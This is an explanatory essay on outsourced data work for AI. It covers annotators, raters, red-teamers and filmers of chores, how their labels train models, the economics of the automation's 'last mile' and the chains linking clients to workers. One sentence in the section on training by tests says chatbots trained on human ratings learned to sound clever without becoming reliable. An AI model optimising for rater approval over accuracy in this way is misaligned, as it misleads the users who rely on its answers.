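# Data workers and the last mile of automation: who does the hidden work in AI, and on whose terms

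## Who data workers are and what they do

Data work is the human labour of collecting, sorting, labelling and checking the data that artificial intelligence (AI) systems need. Before a car's software can tell a pedestrian from a lamp post, people have to mark the pedestrians in many street images, and once the software is running, people check it for errors. Doctors and programmers do some data work as part of their jobs, and so does anyone who picks out the traffic lights to pass a website's security test. Companies outsource much of this work, and *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) uses the term "data work" only for the outsourced part. In this sense, data workers are people paid to do outsourced data work. They help fill the gap between what software can do and what a task requires, which the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri called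 the last mile of automation.

Researchers call data workers annotators, labellers, raters, crowdworkers or microworkers, and employers add titles such as "AI trainer". *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats most of these words as interchangeable. Annotators differ from data collectors, however, in that they attach labels to existing data, while collectors produce or gather the data. A label is a category, score or mark, such as the word "dog" on a photograph or an outline around a cyclist.

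### Four kinds of task

Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020), in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, sorted the work by where it comes in building an AI system. Workers prepare data before a model exists, by generating or annotating it. They also verify what the model produces, and sometimes impersonate it, doing by hand what the customer thinks software is doing. Miceli and Posada applied this scheme to three platforms in Venezuela and to Alamo, an outsourcing company in Buenos Aires, where they collected 210 sets of task instructions and interviewed workers, managers and clients.

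Generating data can be as simple as taking a picture. One task offered workers who wore glasses $2.50 for a photograph of a document showing their prescription. Another platform asked workers for photographs of their relatives, including children, with each person's age and gender typed in. At Alamo, staff photographed their own and their families' identity cards, then made copies with a changed name, address or headshot, because a large e-commerce company wanted software that could detect forgeries.

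Annotation is the most common kind of data work. In a typical platform task, the worker reads a short text and labels it "Sexually Explicit", "Suggestive" or "Non-Sexual", which takes moments. In segmentation, the worker divides a picture, often a street scene, into separate objects and names each one, which can take about an hour per image. The Alamo staff who had produced the forged identity cards then annotated the pictures, sorting them into authentic and fake, marking the altered part of each fake and recording the type of alteration.

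For verification, a worker might see two lists of up to eight search suggestions and pick the better one. Alamo's staff also reviewed posts that the e-commerce company's moderation software had flagged as inappropriate, and confirmed or corrected the software's decision.

Miceli and Posada found only one case of workers impersonating an AI system in their fieldwork. A major social media company had workers play "the assistant" in a conversation, answering a user's questions from a supplied set of facts and giving a scripted apology when the facts didn't cover a question. A single case is weak evidence that the practice is rare, since companies have little reason to advertise it. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study by a union of workers at Google's parent company and an advocacy group, lists further cases, including self-checkout shops that workers in India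 managed remotely and "autonomous" vehicles that technicians guided from hundreds of miles away. The study also points out that people who stand in for a system generate data for training it. Conversations with a human assistant, for instance, serve as examples of how an artificial one should talk.

### How labels enter a model

The oldest route is supervised learning, in which a program works out a rule from examples that come with the right answer. Tubaro and colleagues give the example of workers tagging pictures as "dog" or "other". The program computes an answer for each picture, compares it with the tag, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds on many pictures, it can sort pictures that nobody has tagged. Nobody gives the program a definition of a dog, so it relies entirely on the tags, and a careless tag can distort the rule as much as a careful one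 improves it.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, begin their training without any labelling by workers. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes three training stages, the first of which is self-supervised learning. The model predicts a missing or following word in a text, and its prediction is compared with the real word. A model at this stage can continue a text fluently, but it has had no particular training in answering questions helpfully or refusing dangerous requests.

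Workers supply that training in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they write model answers, and developers train the chatbot on those answers much as they would train a model on tagged pictures. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the chatbot produces two answers to the same question, and a worker picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. They usually assume that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores, so equal scores mean an even chance. Further training then shifts the chatbot towards answers that score highly. The reward model can score far more answers than any workforce could read, so the choices of a few thousand people can shape replies to questions that none of them saw.

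Developers also use labels to evaluate models. They hold back some labelled examples, run the finished model on them and count how often its output matches the label. When a question has no single right answer, workers rate the outputs directly. They also do red-teaming, which means writing provocative prompts to draw out false, biased or harmful replies before the public does.

Training and testing both need a set of labels that count as correct, which practitioners call the ground truth. Smart and colleagues argue that it is better understood as an agreement among people than as a measurement. The group is usually rather small, with model developers and subject experts settling the definitions and handing them down to annotators. A model with 95 per cent accuracy therefore agrees with the labels 95 times in 100, but the labels themselves may be wrong. If a wolf is labelled as a dog, a model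 that correctly answers "other" is marked wrong. Someone could catch that error by looking at the animal again, but there is no similar check for the line between "Suggestive" and "Non-Sexual", which depends on where somebody decided to draw it.

### Clients, outsourcing companies and platforms

The client, often called the "requester" in research papers, is the organisation that orders the data and sets the task. It may be a technology giant, a start-up or a university laboratory, and it seldom deals with workers directly. An outsourcing company, or BPO (for business process outsourcing), employs or contracts data workers, supervises them through human managers and sells what they produce. A manager explains the task, a team leader answers questions about it, and a reviewer checks the finished work. A platform is a website that hands out tasks to registered workers, most of whom work at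 home, and supervises them mainly by software. The law usually treats them as independent contractors. Outsourcing companies charge clients considerably more per piece than platforms do. According to Miceli and Posada, many clients pay the higher price because they expect better data and have somebody to talk to. A company can combine both models. Clickworker, a German firm, runs an open marketplace for small tasks and a managed service for larger clients. It is also one of the ways workers get access to UHRS, a platform that serves only Microsoft.

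### The workforce in 2025 and 2026

AFP's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) reports that Ephantus Kanyugi, a 30-year-old Kenyan, has labelled images since 2018. To train a system that writes autopsy reports, labellers sort thousands of crime-scene photographs, zoom in on the bodies and outline the wounds. Kanyugi described whole days of this work with no mental health support. Michael Geoffrey Asia, whom Koebler (2026) interviewed for *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, spent eight hours a day annotating pornographic video frame by frame for a data labelling company. He then took a second job as the person behind AI companion chatbots, exchanging sexual messages with strangers while software assigned him characters to play. He did both jobs on the same day from the same laptop, and after some months he had insomnia and post-traumatic stress. Kanyugi and Asia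 are both officers of the Data Labelers Association, a Nairobi workers' group, so they are not a random sample of data workers.

Some Kenyans take the work without knowing what it is. James Oyange told Cockerell (2025, *In Kenya’s slums, they’re doing our digital dirty work*) that he had expected a customer service job in a call centre. Instead, the outsourcing company that hired him had him watch violent and abusive posts and remove them for social media firms. This kind of content moderation overlaps with data work, because much of the text used to train language models comes from sites that moderators have already cleaned.

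*Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of platform workers, with 639 complete responses to an Arabic questionnaire posted as a task on two platforms in 2024. The typical respondent is a man under 35 with a science or technical degree who spends about twelve hours a week on platforms. Nearly half have another job. They label images and text, transcribe recordings and judge advertisements, and more of them had worked on UHRS than on any other platform. Several suspected that their qualifications counted against them. One focus group participant asked, "Should I let go of my engineering degree and not mention it?" The study defines data work broadly, including people paid to like and view social media posts, on the grounds that likes and views train recommendation software.

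In the United States, AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They found respondents through social media and workers' networks, which probably favours people with complaints, but the descriptions of the tasks are detailed and consistent. One woman rated a chatbot's answers for Google through GlobalLogic, a contractor. She judged each answer for factual accuracy, tone, grammar, punctuation and relevance. She became good at the work and enjoyed it, but then the company changed her tasks without warning. Her tasks now vary from day to day and make little use of what she had learned. Kirn Gill II, who works for another contractor, Telus, compares the results that two versions of Google's search algorithm return for the same query, and ranks them by how well they meet the user's needs. About a third of the respondents reported a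 disability, and some interviewees said that remote work with flexible hours was the only kind they could manage.

As chatbots improve, demand for specialists grows because ordinary readers can no longer tell whether an answer in chemistry or mathematics is right. Outlier, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI, has advertised for experts in biology, in Malay and in computer coding in Spanish, at hourly rates far above those for simple labelling. Part of the specialist's job is to write questions that the model gets wrong, since questions it already answers well don't show what needs correcting. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that workers had two hours for each task to keep testing the AI until it failed, and received no pay if it didn't. Under these terms, specialists were more likely to go unpaid as the model improved. A biologist with a doctorate recalled that the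 company had recruited people with doctorates for their particular fields but, apart from one task, gave them the same work as everyone else.

The newest group of data workers films itself doing physical tasks. The Star's *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026) describes Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, a housewife who straps a smartphone to her head and films herself slicing mangoes. *The Gig Workers who are Training Humanoid Robots at Home* (Kim, 2026) describes Zeus, a medical student in central Nigeria who comes home from the hospital, turns on a ring light and records himself putting a sheet on his bed, slowly, so that his hands stay in the frame. Developers want this footage because robots, like image classifiers, can learn from examples, and the web has far less first-person video of ordinary chores than it has text.

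Micro1, one of the companies that recruit people to film tasks such as cooking, gardening and pet care, sends each of them headgear for a camera, instructions and a task list, and expects at least ten hours of video a week, according to the Californian broadcaster KEYT. Hadid (2026), in *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India*, found men and women across India doing the same kind of work. Delivery couriers can do such work between orders. Bloomberg Government's *DoorDash’s New Paid Gigs Turn Couriers Into AI, Robot Trainers* (2026) describes an app that pays them to film themselves loading a dishwasher or to record an unscripted conversation in Spanish.

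In 2025 AWU-CWA and TechEquity described collecting data as something data workers did occasionally, but that may be changing. Shao's *In the Race for Robot Training Data* reported in November 2026 that Memories.ai, a start-up whose founders came from Meta, had launched a platform for gig workers with cameras and counted three frontier AI labs (companies that build the most capable models) among its customers. The filming has begun with household chores, but Micro1's head of robotics data, Arian Sadeghi, expects to need separate footage from factories, shops, nursing homes and hospitals, because people move differently in each.

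## Why automation leaves work for people, and whether it still does

The people who film their housework for robot developers have a job that barely existed a few years ago and may disappear once the robots work. In their book *Ghost Work*, Gray and Suri (2019) argue that automation regularly produces jobs like this, a pattern they call the "paradox of automation's last mile". Developers automate a task, the software handles most cases, and people handle the rest. Their answers also serve as training data, so the software improves and that work disappears. By then somebody has usually thought of a new use for AI, and people are needed again for the cases the software can't handle.

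Content moderation is one of the book's examples. Social media companies had little need for it until the web became mainstream. When they needed more than their automatic filters could handle, they paid people to review the content the filters couldn't classify. Joan, a Houston woman who cared for her elderly mother, sorted pictures that users had flagged as offensive. She found the work on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a platform for small online tasks, and earned about $40 in a ten-hour day.

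Gray and Suri write that nobody can be sure the last mile, the gap between what a person can do and what a computer can do, will ever close, because the finish line moves whenever people imagine new applications. In the same passage they make a much bolder claim, that "the desire to eliminate human labor always generates new tasks for humans". Their five-year study of four platforms in the United States and India, with more than 200 interviews, shows that automation was generating such tasks in the 2010s, but it can't show that this always happens.

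The book also describes the new work as temporary. When Mitt Romney used the phrase "binders full of women" in the 2012 presidential campaign, it shot up Twitter's list of trending topics, and Twitter needed people to work out immediately whether the cause was a hack, a glitch or real interest. Such demand ends when the event has passed, so the paradox does not guarantee anyone a steady job. The journalist Karen Hao, who interviewed Gray when the book came out, described workers who train algorithms until they have automated their own jobs away. Both accounts can be true, because the total amount of human work need not fall even though each job ends. Gray repeated the argument during the Covid-19 pandemic, when, according to CFR's *The Robots are Coming, but We’ll Still Have a Global Digital Underclass*, automation and ghost work were growing together.

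Gray and Suri cite precedents from the 19th century, when women and children on farms assembled matchstick boxes for pennies apiece. They also cite the car assembly line, and the medical transcription and call-centre work that companies moved to poorer countries in the late 1990s. In each case the jobs were small and repetitive, and the workers saw little of the larger product and had little security. These cases are better evidence of how companies organise the work that machines leave for people than of how long such work lasts.

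### Why software leaves a remainder

The board game go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so DeepMind's AlphaGo program could improve by playing against itself. Gray and Suri contrast this with choosing the best wedding venue. Nobody can list everything that makes a venue good, couples want different things, and there is no set of correct choices to train on. In other tasks, the right answer keeps changing, as with slang or tax law.

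*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) uses two older ideas to explain which jobs resist automation. Moravec's paradox is that things people find easy, such as picking up a cup, are often hard for machines. Polanyi's paradox is that people do many things using tacit knowledge, which they can't fully put into words and so can't write down as instructions. The index also accounts for how much digital data exists about a task, since AI handles well-recorded tasks more easily. Construction and maintenance workers have the lowest risk on the index.

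*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) gives a simpler reason in a footnote: nobody would need annotation if the true answer were already available for every item. Developers pay for labels only where they lack answers, so data work will always be close to what current software can't do.

The book is dated on exactly where that edge lies. In 2019 it said that filters couldn't always tell a thumb from a penis, let alone hate speech from sarcasm, which describes the software of the time. Its reasons for expecting some work to be left for people have held up better than its examples of that work.

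### The Uber identity check

In 2016 Uber introduced a check in which drivers photograph themselves and software compares the picture with the one on record. Gray and Suri imagine a driver in Chicago, Sam, who has just shaved off his beard. The pictures don't match, so the software suspends his account just as a passenger requests a ride. The software sends both photographs to a platform called CrowdFlower, where Ayesha, a woman working from home in Hyderabad, accepts the task of comparing them. She has to finish before a timer runs out, or she earns nothing. She confirms the match in time, and Sam's account is working again as he reaches the kerb.

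The scene is a reconstruction. The researchers spent time with Ayesha and workers like her but never watched her do this task. By their figures, a person might be checking about one in every 100 Uber pickups in the United States, or roughly 13,000 a day.

The example also shows that "last mile" can mean two things. One is a gap in capability, in this case the software's failure to recognise a man without his beard. The other is the worker's place at the end of a chain. Uber passes the task to CrowdFlower, which passes it to Ayesha, who has no meaningful way to complain if a reviewer rejects her answer. The two don't have to occur together. Salaried staff can do the work that software can't. Handshake AI, an American data company, employs about 800 experts full time, according to Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. And a worker can remain at the end of a chain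 even after the software can do the task, perhaps because a regulation requires a human check or because the client finds people cheaper. So even if AI companies still need people, it doesn't follow that those people must work on Ayesha's terms.

### When human work grows

Whether better automation means more or less human work depends on a few quantities. Suppose a service handles N cases. Software completes a share a of them by itself, and people check a share v of the ones it completes. The number of human tasks is then

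N[(1 − a) + a·v]

The first term in the brackets covers the cases that software can't finish and the second covers the checks.

In an invented example, a service handles one million cases a month and automates 95 per cent of them, and nobody checks the automated cases. People handle the other 50,000. The developers then raise the automated share to 99 per cent, and the service becomes so popular that it handles ten million cases a month. People now handle 100,000 cases, twice as many as before, even though the share that reaches them has fallen from 5 per cent to 1 per cent.

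It doubled because volume grew faster than the remainder shrank. Without checks, human work grows only if

N₁/N₀ > (1 − a₀)/(1 − a₁)

where 0 marks the values before the change and 1 the values after it. In the illustration the right-hand side is 0.05/0.01, or 5, and volume grew tenfold. If it had grown only fourfold, people would have had 40,000 tasks, fewer than they started with. So the paradox is a conditional claim. It holds where demand outruns improvement and fails elsewhere, and nothing about automation guarantees either outcome.

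The condition also gets harder to meet as software improves. The Uber figures imply about 1.3 million pickups a day. If better face matching had cut the share of pickups needing a human check from one in 100 to one in 1,000, Uber would have needed 13 million pickups a day to produce the same 13,000 checks.

If people in the illustration audit 2 per cent of the automated cases, their work rises from 69,000 tasks to 298,000, and volume has to grow only about 2.3 times, instead of five, for human work to increase. As the automated share approaches 100 per cent, the formula simplifies to N·v. The amount of human work then depends on how much checking somebody decides to pay for or a regulator demands, and no longer directly on the software's shortcomings.

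Tasks also differ in length. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), a mathematical model of a firm, counts workers' time instead. In this model AI completes a share r of the tasks, workers check every one of its results, and they redo the faulty ones. The time required is

(1 − r) + (t_v + h·t_r)·r

where t_v is the time to check a result, h the chance that it is faulty and t_r the time to redo it, all measured against the time the task takes by hand. It follows that automation saves labour only if t_v + h·t_r is less than 1. If checking takes a fifth as long as doing the task, and one result in ten needs redoing from scratch, each automated task still takes 30 per cent of the old time. With slow checks and frequent faults, a firm could need more labour than before.

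For *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), a language model rated the strength of evidence in 35 legal cases, and 35 workers from the platform Prolific were paid $16 an hour to check its ratings. They adjusted 229 of the 435 items, slightly more than half. An adjustment doesn't prove that the model was wrong, and the paper treats the model's ratings as comparable to the workers'. But a client who wanted the adjusted ratings would still have had to pay someone to check every item.

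Both formulas describe a single service that is already running. They leave out the people who label training examples before launch, as well as new services, which move the finish line. A mature service may need fewer people every year while its owner starts three others, each with a low automated share and no training examples yet. Whether the total number of workers rises depends on how quickly new uses appear compared with how quickly old ones mature, which can't be calculated from a formula for one service.

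### Stronger claims, and a more neutral one

The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who helped devise the scheme of trainers, verifiers and imitators, argues that AI will always depend on data work. In an interview reported in Arets's *The myth of automation*, he says that developers must keep training their systems, adapting them to new customers' requirements and checking them for errors. Casilli also objects to how forecasters predict job losses. They split an occupation into tasks, estimate that AI can do, for instance, 60 per cent of them, and conclude that the job will disappear, although in practice employees often just get other tasks. On this view, automation makes work different and worse but does not reduce the amount of it.

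There is a good case that AI still depends on human workers, but it doesn't establish how many. The claim would be true even if AI needed only a handful of auditors. Casilli gives a ballpark figure of 150 million workers and growing, which he attributes to World Bank or Oxford estimates. Those estimates cover online gig workers of every kind, including designers, translators and programmers, so they don't show how many people do data work or whether that number is rising.

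Casilli also defines the work very broadly, to include practically everyone with a smartphone, paid or not. Here he comes close to the informatics scholars Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi, who coined "heteromation" for arrangements in which computer systems leave essential work to people and the systems' owners collect most of the value. Their book *Heteromation, and Other Stories of Computing and Capitalism* (2017) covers MTurk, but also self-service and social media, where users do the work unpaid. The defining feature of heteromation is who benefits. Customers scan their own shopping because that saves the shop wages, and the arrangement can continue even if a machine could do the scanning. The idea therefore explains why human work might outlast the technical need for it, but is less useful for working out how much human work the technology itself requires.

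*No Last Mile* (2026) makes an economic argument that the work won't end, which is also Casilli's view. The title means that there is no final stretch after which developers are finished, because a system's capability depreciates as the world changes, new edge cases turn up and standards move. Someone has to keep monitoring and refreshing the system, so demand for human data settles above zero even as AI models improve. The paper acknowledges that its economic model is simplified, and the model leaves out the market power of platforms. It also assumes that people will do the refreshing, which evidence from the past two years calls into question.

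In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that automation can raise or lower demand for people's work. They treat production as a range of tasks, some done by machines and some by people. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which they call displacement, but it also makes production cheaper, which can raise demand for the tasks that people still do. Separately, new tasks arise in which people have the advantage. They estimate that in the United States, new tasks made up for almost all the displacement between 1947 and 1987, but for only about half of it over the following thirty years. This counts against the word "always" in *Ghost Work*, because new tasks kept coming but often too slowly to make up for the displacement.

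Generative AI has created some work for people. *Generative AI & Changing Work* (2025), a review of studies of highly skilled workers, found that people who adopted these tools to save time also had to manage them, which includes checking their output. The review leaves open whether AI will take over the checking too, though AI has begun to do so in data work.

### Models as labellers

In 2022 researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, published a way to train a model on written principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft using a principle and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices train the reward model in place of human choices. In the original experiment people still judged which answers were more helpful, but the model judged which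 were more harmless, so a short list of principles replaced a great many individual human judgements. Developers also use synthetic data, examples generated by a model, and often use another model to filter out the bad ones.

Researchers now use models in the same way for ordinary labelling. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) collected human ratings of how meaningful people find various work tasks, then used language models to extend the ratings to many more. On most of the questions, fewer than 1 per cent of the model's ratings differed from a person's by two or more points on a five-point scale. In one disagreement, the model rated reviewing, classifying and recording survey data as routine, while a human annotator saw creativity and moral judgement in it.

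A model's labels can closely match people's and still be wrong. Harvey and colleagues point out that annotators can agree because they misread the instructions in the same way, and a model that imitates them will repeat the mistake. For a client deciding whom to pay, though, agreement is often enough. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) concluded that people were still better at handling sarcasm, ambiguity and subtle context, and that models were too inconsistent to replace them fully. It relied partly on earlier studies, and models have improved a great deal since, so it is better evidence of where people kept their advantage longest than of where they are ahead today.

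Human annotators' work is often poor, too. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared people and language models at deciding whether "they" in a sentence is singular or plural. The researchers had to discard the answers of 23 of their 41 crowdworkers. Crowdworkers nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples, while local students, who got 80.8 per cent right, cost $68.75. Per 100 correct answers, the crowdworkers cost $59.82, and the same calculation gives about $85 for the students. The paper mentions another research project that paid $104 in fees for large-scale annotation by a model. It warns against treating such fees as the true cost, because AI companies currently sell their services at a considerable loss. The warning is fair, but clients pay only the subsidised price, and human annotators have to compete with that price while the subsidy lasts.

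Some workers have been using AI to do their tasks. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* cites a 2023 Swiss study which estimated that up to 46 per cent of MTurk workers were doing so. The study tested only text summarisation, so the figure doesn't describe everything on the platform. It does explain why clients grew wary, since a client who pays for a human summary and receives a chatbot's could have asked the chatbot directly.

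### The end of Mechanical Turk

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk (MTurk) in 2005 under the tagline "Artificial Artificial Intelligence". The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reports that the company stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026. Two months later it shut the platform down. Customers of Amazon's labelling service, SageMaker Ground Truth, and its human-review service, Augmented AI, can no longer send work to MTurk's workers either, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026).

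The Next Web treats the closure of Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) as something like the end of the last mile. The service existed because some jobs were easy for people and hard for machines, and The Next Web argues that this gap has closed. This is plausible for the short text and image tasks that filled much of MTurk. But TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) notes that Amazon gave no specific reason, and rivals such as Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific were still recruiting people to train models. MTurk could also have closed because it lost customers to those rivals.

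The layoffs at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are easier to interpret because the company explained them. In September 2025 it dismissed about 500 of the people who labelled data for its chatbot, Grok. Gulf News' *Elon Musk’s xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up* quotes the internal email, in which xAI told staff that it no longer needed most of its "generalist AI tutor positions" and would expand its team of specialists. Membership of the annotators' chat channel fell from 1,500 to just over 1,000. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators* also reports that xAI announced at the same time that it would increase its specialists tenfold. Both articles rely on Business Insider, so they count as one source, and the announced expansion may never happen. However, the shift from generalists to specialists matches what the rest of the industry was doing.

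### From labels to tests

The change is partly due to how developers now train models. iFeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese version of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, explains that chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever without becoming reliable. Programming was an exception because a computer can run code to check whether it works. A model can attempt a problem thousands of times while an automatic test passes or fails each attempt. Training then favours whatever led to a pass, without anyone having to rate the attempts.

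People still have to write the problems and the tests, and they make mistakes. SWE-bench Verified was a widely used set of programming problems that professional developers had screened before OpenAI released it in 2024. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since stopped using it, after an audit of 138 problems found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. OpenAI had picked problems for the audit that models often failed, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. The case is still a fairly good example of the depreciation described in *No Last Mile*. As models improved, a growing share of their apparent failures came from faults in the tests, and finding those faults took more expert work.

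Most professions have no automatic test comparable to running code, since no program can establish that, say, a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write down what makes work in their field good. A model can use the resulting list of criteria, called a rubric, in place of an automatic test to grade as many answers as the developers like.

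The iFeng article describes a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who had lost her livelihood in content marketing to AI. She clicked on another company's advertisement for copywriting jobs from $45 an hour and reached the website of Mercor, a company that sells training data. Mercor later invited her to apply, and an AI interviewer called Melvin questioned her about her CV. She then joined a project where several hundred people invented requests that a user might make, wrote an ideal answer to each and listed in detail what made it ideal. A single task took hours. Managers referred to the AI company only as "the client". The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it had been cancelled.

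Her story fits the paradox well. Software took over her old job, its developers needed a new kind of human work, and the new work was temporary. It also shows that an hour of such work now yields much more than it used to. An annotator who picks the better of two answers contributes one comparison, while a rubric that takes an afternoon to write can score thousands of answers, including answers from models that don't exist yet. By writing rubrics, experts make it possible to bring v, the share of results that people check, close to zero.

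In China, too, Huxiu reports that demand has shifted from tagging pictures and text to tasks, simulated working environments and "verifiers", programs that decide whether a model has succeeded. A single record of how a real user behaved can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and a record of a complete piece of office work for around 10,000. That money doesn't necessarily reach the people who do the work. Huxiu describes a five-million-yuan order that passed through layers of subcontractors until each item paid between 1.5 and 3 yuan. Only the first 5 per cent of the data was carefully annotated, and the rest was padding.

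### What the spending shows

Mercor began in 2023 as a website that matched engineers abroad with technology companies, and switched to training data because AI developers kept asking it for professionals. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 per contractor per day, or three hours' work at $45 an hour. Recruiters have advertised up to $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), though an advertised maximum is a poor guide to typical earnings.

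*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises a financial document that The Information obtained. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than a year earlier and more than in the whole of 2025. About two thirds of that, roughly $410 million, went to contractors. In June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year. Two thirds of that is about $3.7 million a day, close to The Star's figure, so the reports are at least consistent with each other.

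Other companies have grown by meeting the same demand. In *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, Hornstein and Weinberg describe rising sales at Handshake, which hires lawyers, doctors and people with doctorates to grade AI answers. *Feeding the machine* compares Scale AI with its competitor Surge AI, which recruited more selectively, had tighter quality controls and paid around $30 an hour. Surge reportedly took in more than $1 billion in a year when Scale made $870 million.

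This spending could fall quickly. Companies that build AI models accounted for about 91 per cent of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, so a few purchasing decisions could halve that revenue. Meta has already suspended its work with Mercor over a security breach. Chinese buyers have begun training a model with and without a supplier's data, comparing the results and blacklisting suppliers whose data makes no difference. Huxiu puts China's entire budget for the most advanced data at no more than about two billion yuan a year, which is small compared with the valuations of the companies competing for it.

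Mercor seems to expect people to take a smaller share. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds simulated environments in which models can learn from the outcome of their own actions. Some researchers think such environments will replace part of the human feedback. 茄子 reports that Mercor also forecasts a rise in its gross margin from 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 56 per cent in 2030, which would leave at most 44 per cent of revenue for contractors. Total payments to them could still grow if sales grew fast enough to offset the smaller share, which is a version of the condition in the formula.

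### More work, less work or other workers

Spending is a poor guide to the amount of work because rates differ so widely. A thousand dollars would have bought 250 hours of Joan's time on MTurk. It buys about 22 hours of copywriting at the $45 that Katya saw advertised, and two and a half hours of an attorney's time at the top advertised rate. An AI company could replace a large generalist workforce with a small expert one, spend several times as much and still use fewer hours. If all of Mercor's contractors earned $45 an hour, the $410 million it paid them in half a year would amount to some nine million hours, roughly what 9,000 full-time employees would work in that time. It is uncertain whether this makes up for the hours lost on MTurk and similar platforms, because there is no comparable record of the hours people worked there.

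It is much clearer that the work has moved to different people. General annotators have lost work, most obviously in short text tasks, while lawyers, doctors, scientists and programmers have gained it. But the newest demand extends to people without degrees. Robot developers pay housewives and couriers to record chores, because tasks like washing up are easy for people and hard for machines, an example of Moravec's paradox. Few companies had any use for such recordings ten years ago, and they are the best recent example of new goals for automation creating new work for people.

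So the evidence favours the cautious version of the paradox. Seven years after the book, and with far more capable software, new uses of AI have kept creating tasks for people. There is no good evidence that they have created more work in total, and the new tasks have mostly gone to different people. Joan's years of practice at judging flagged pictures don't qualify her to write a rubric for a legal brief. For somebody in her position, Mercor's growth doesn't make up for MTurk's closure, even if total hours across the industry were unchanged.

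## The chain from client to worker

Katya, the copywriter who wrote model answers for Mercor, knew the AI company behind the project only as "the client". Many data workers know just as little about who their work is for. An order usually passes through several layers of managers, and sometimes several companies, before it reaches the worker.

### From a canteen to Antananarivo

An international catering company wanted canteen tills that could recognise the food on a customer's tray and work out the bill. *The problem with annotation* (Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli, 2023) traces how this became a job for annotators in Madagascar. The researchers interviewed 26 data workers and eight employees of French start-ups for this case and one other, and changed the companies' names.

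A Paris start-up, which the researchers call Automatik, designed the software. Its "solution architects" found out what the catering company needed and, with help from data scientists, drafted a labelling guide. Team leaders at an outsourcing company of about 100 people in Antananarivo, Madagascar's capital, studied the guide and trained the annotators, who outlined and labelled each item on photographs of trays. Other workers in Antananarivo checked the labels, then Automatik audited them in France. Once the tills were in use, canteen staff corrected the software's mistakes, as did customers, who were not paid for it.

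The annotators' client was Automatik, whose own client was the catering company. The guide was the main link between them. An annotator could follow it perfectly without knowing why the catering company wanted new tills. If the solution architects had misunderstood something, the annotators in Antananarivo would receive the mistake as a correct instruction.

### Inside the outsourcing company

In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) looked more closely at the layers within such companies, observing two of them in June and July 2019. One, in Buenos Aires, employed around 200 data workers on regular salaries, mostly young people from very poor neighbourhoods. The other, in Sofia, had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, who were refugees and migrants from the Middle East. Both practised impact sourcing, the deliberate hiring of people from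 poor or marginalised groups. The study's 24 interviews also included some with managers at three larger outsourcing companies, with operations in Iraq, Kenya and India, and with four people at a Berlin company that orders labelled images.

The researchers draw the work as a stack of layers with the annotators at the bottom. Pay, status and authority over the labels differ from layer to layer. The client normally decides which categories exist and writes the instructions. The outsourcing company has project managers, team leaders, reviewers and quality analysts. The analysts measure the team's accuracy and speed, and their figures also help to sell the service. One analyst in Buenos Aires expected clients who received useful figures on quality to buy more hours.

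Annotators choose among the categories in the instructions. The Buenos Aires company paid its annotators for their time, including the extra minutes they spent on pictures that were hard to interpret. The freelancers in Sofia earned a fixed sum per picture or, on some projects, per annotation, so they were not paid for those extra minutes.

People at different layers of the chain also know different amounts about a project. On one project in Sofia, annotators outlined damage to cars in pictures. The founder believed the pictures would train an app for insurance customers, but wasn't certain. Ali, who picked the annotators, briefed them and reviewed their work every day, had no idea what the pictures were for. He hadn't asked, because the instructions normally contained all the team needed. Such gaps were very common among the annotators in Sofia and somewhat less common in Buenos Aires.

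In a small company, one person may fill roles in several of these layers. Ali worked as an annotator, a reviewer and a project manager, while the founder dealt with clients and made the final quality check. Large orders can add more parties to the chain. Some clients send the same data to several outsourcing companies and compare the results, or hire consultants to evaluate the companies' performance. An outsourcing company that is short of staff may pass part of an order to another.

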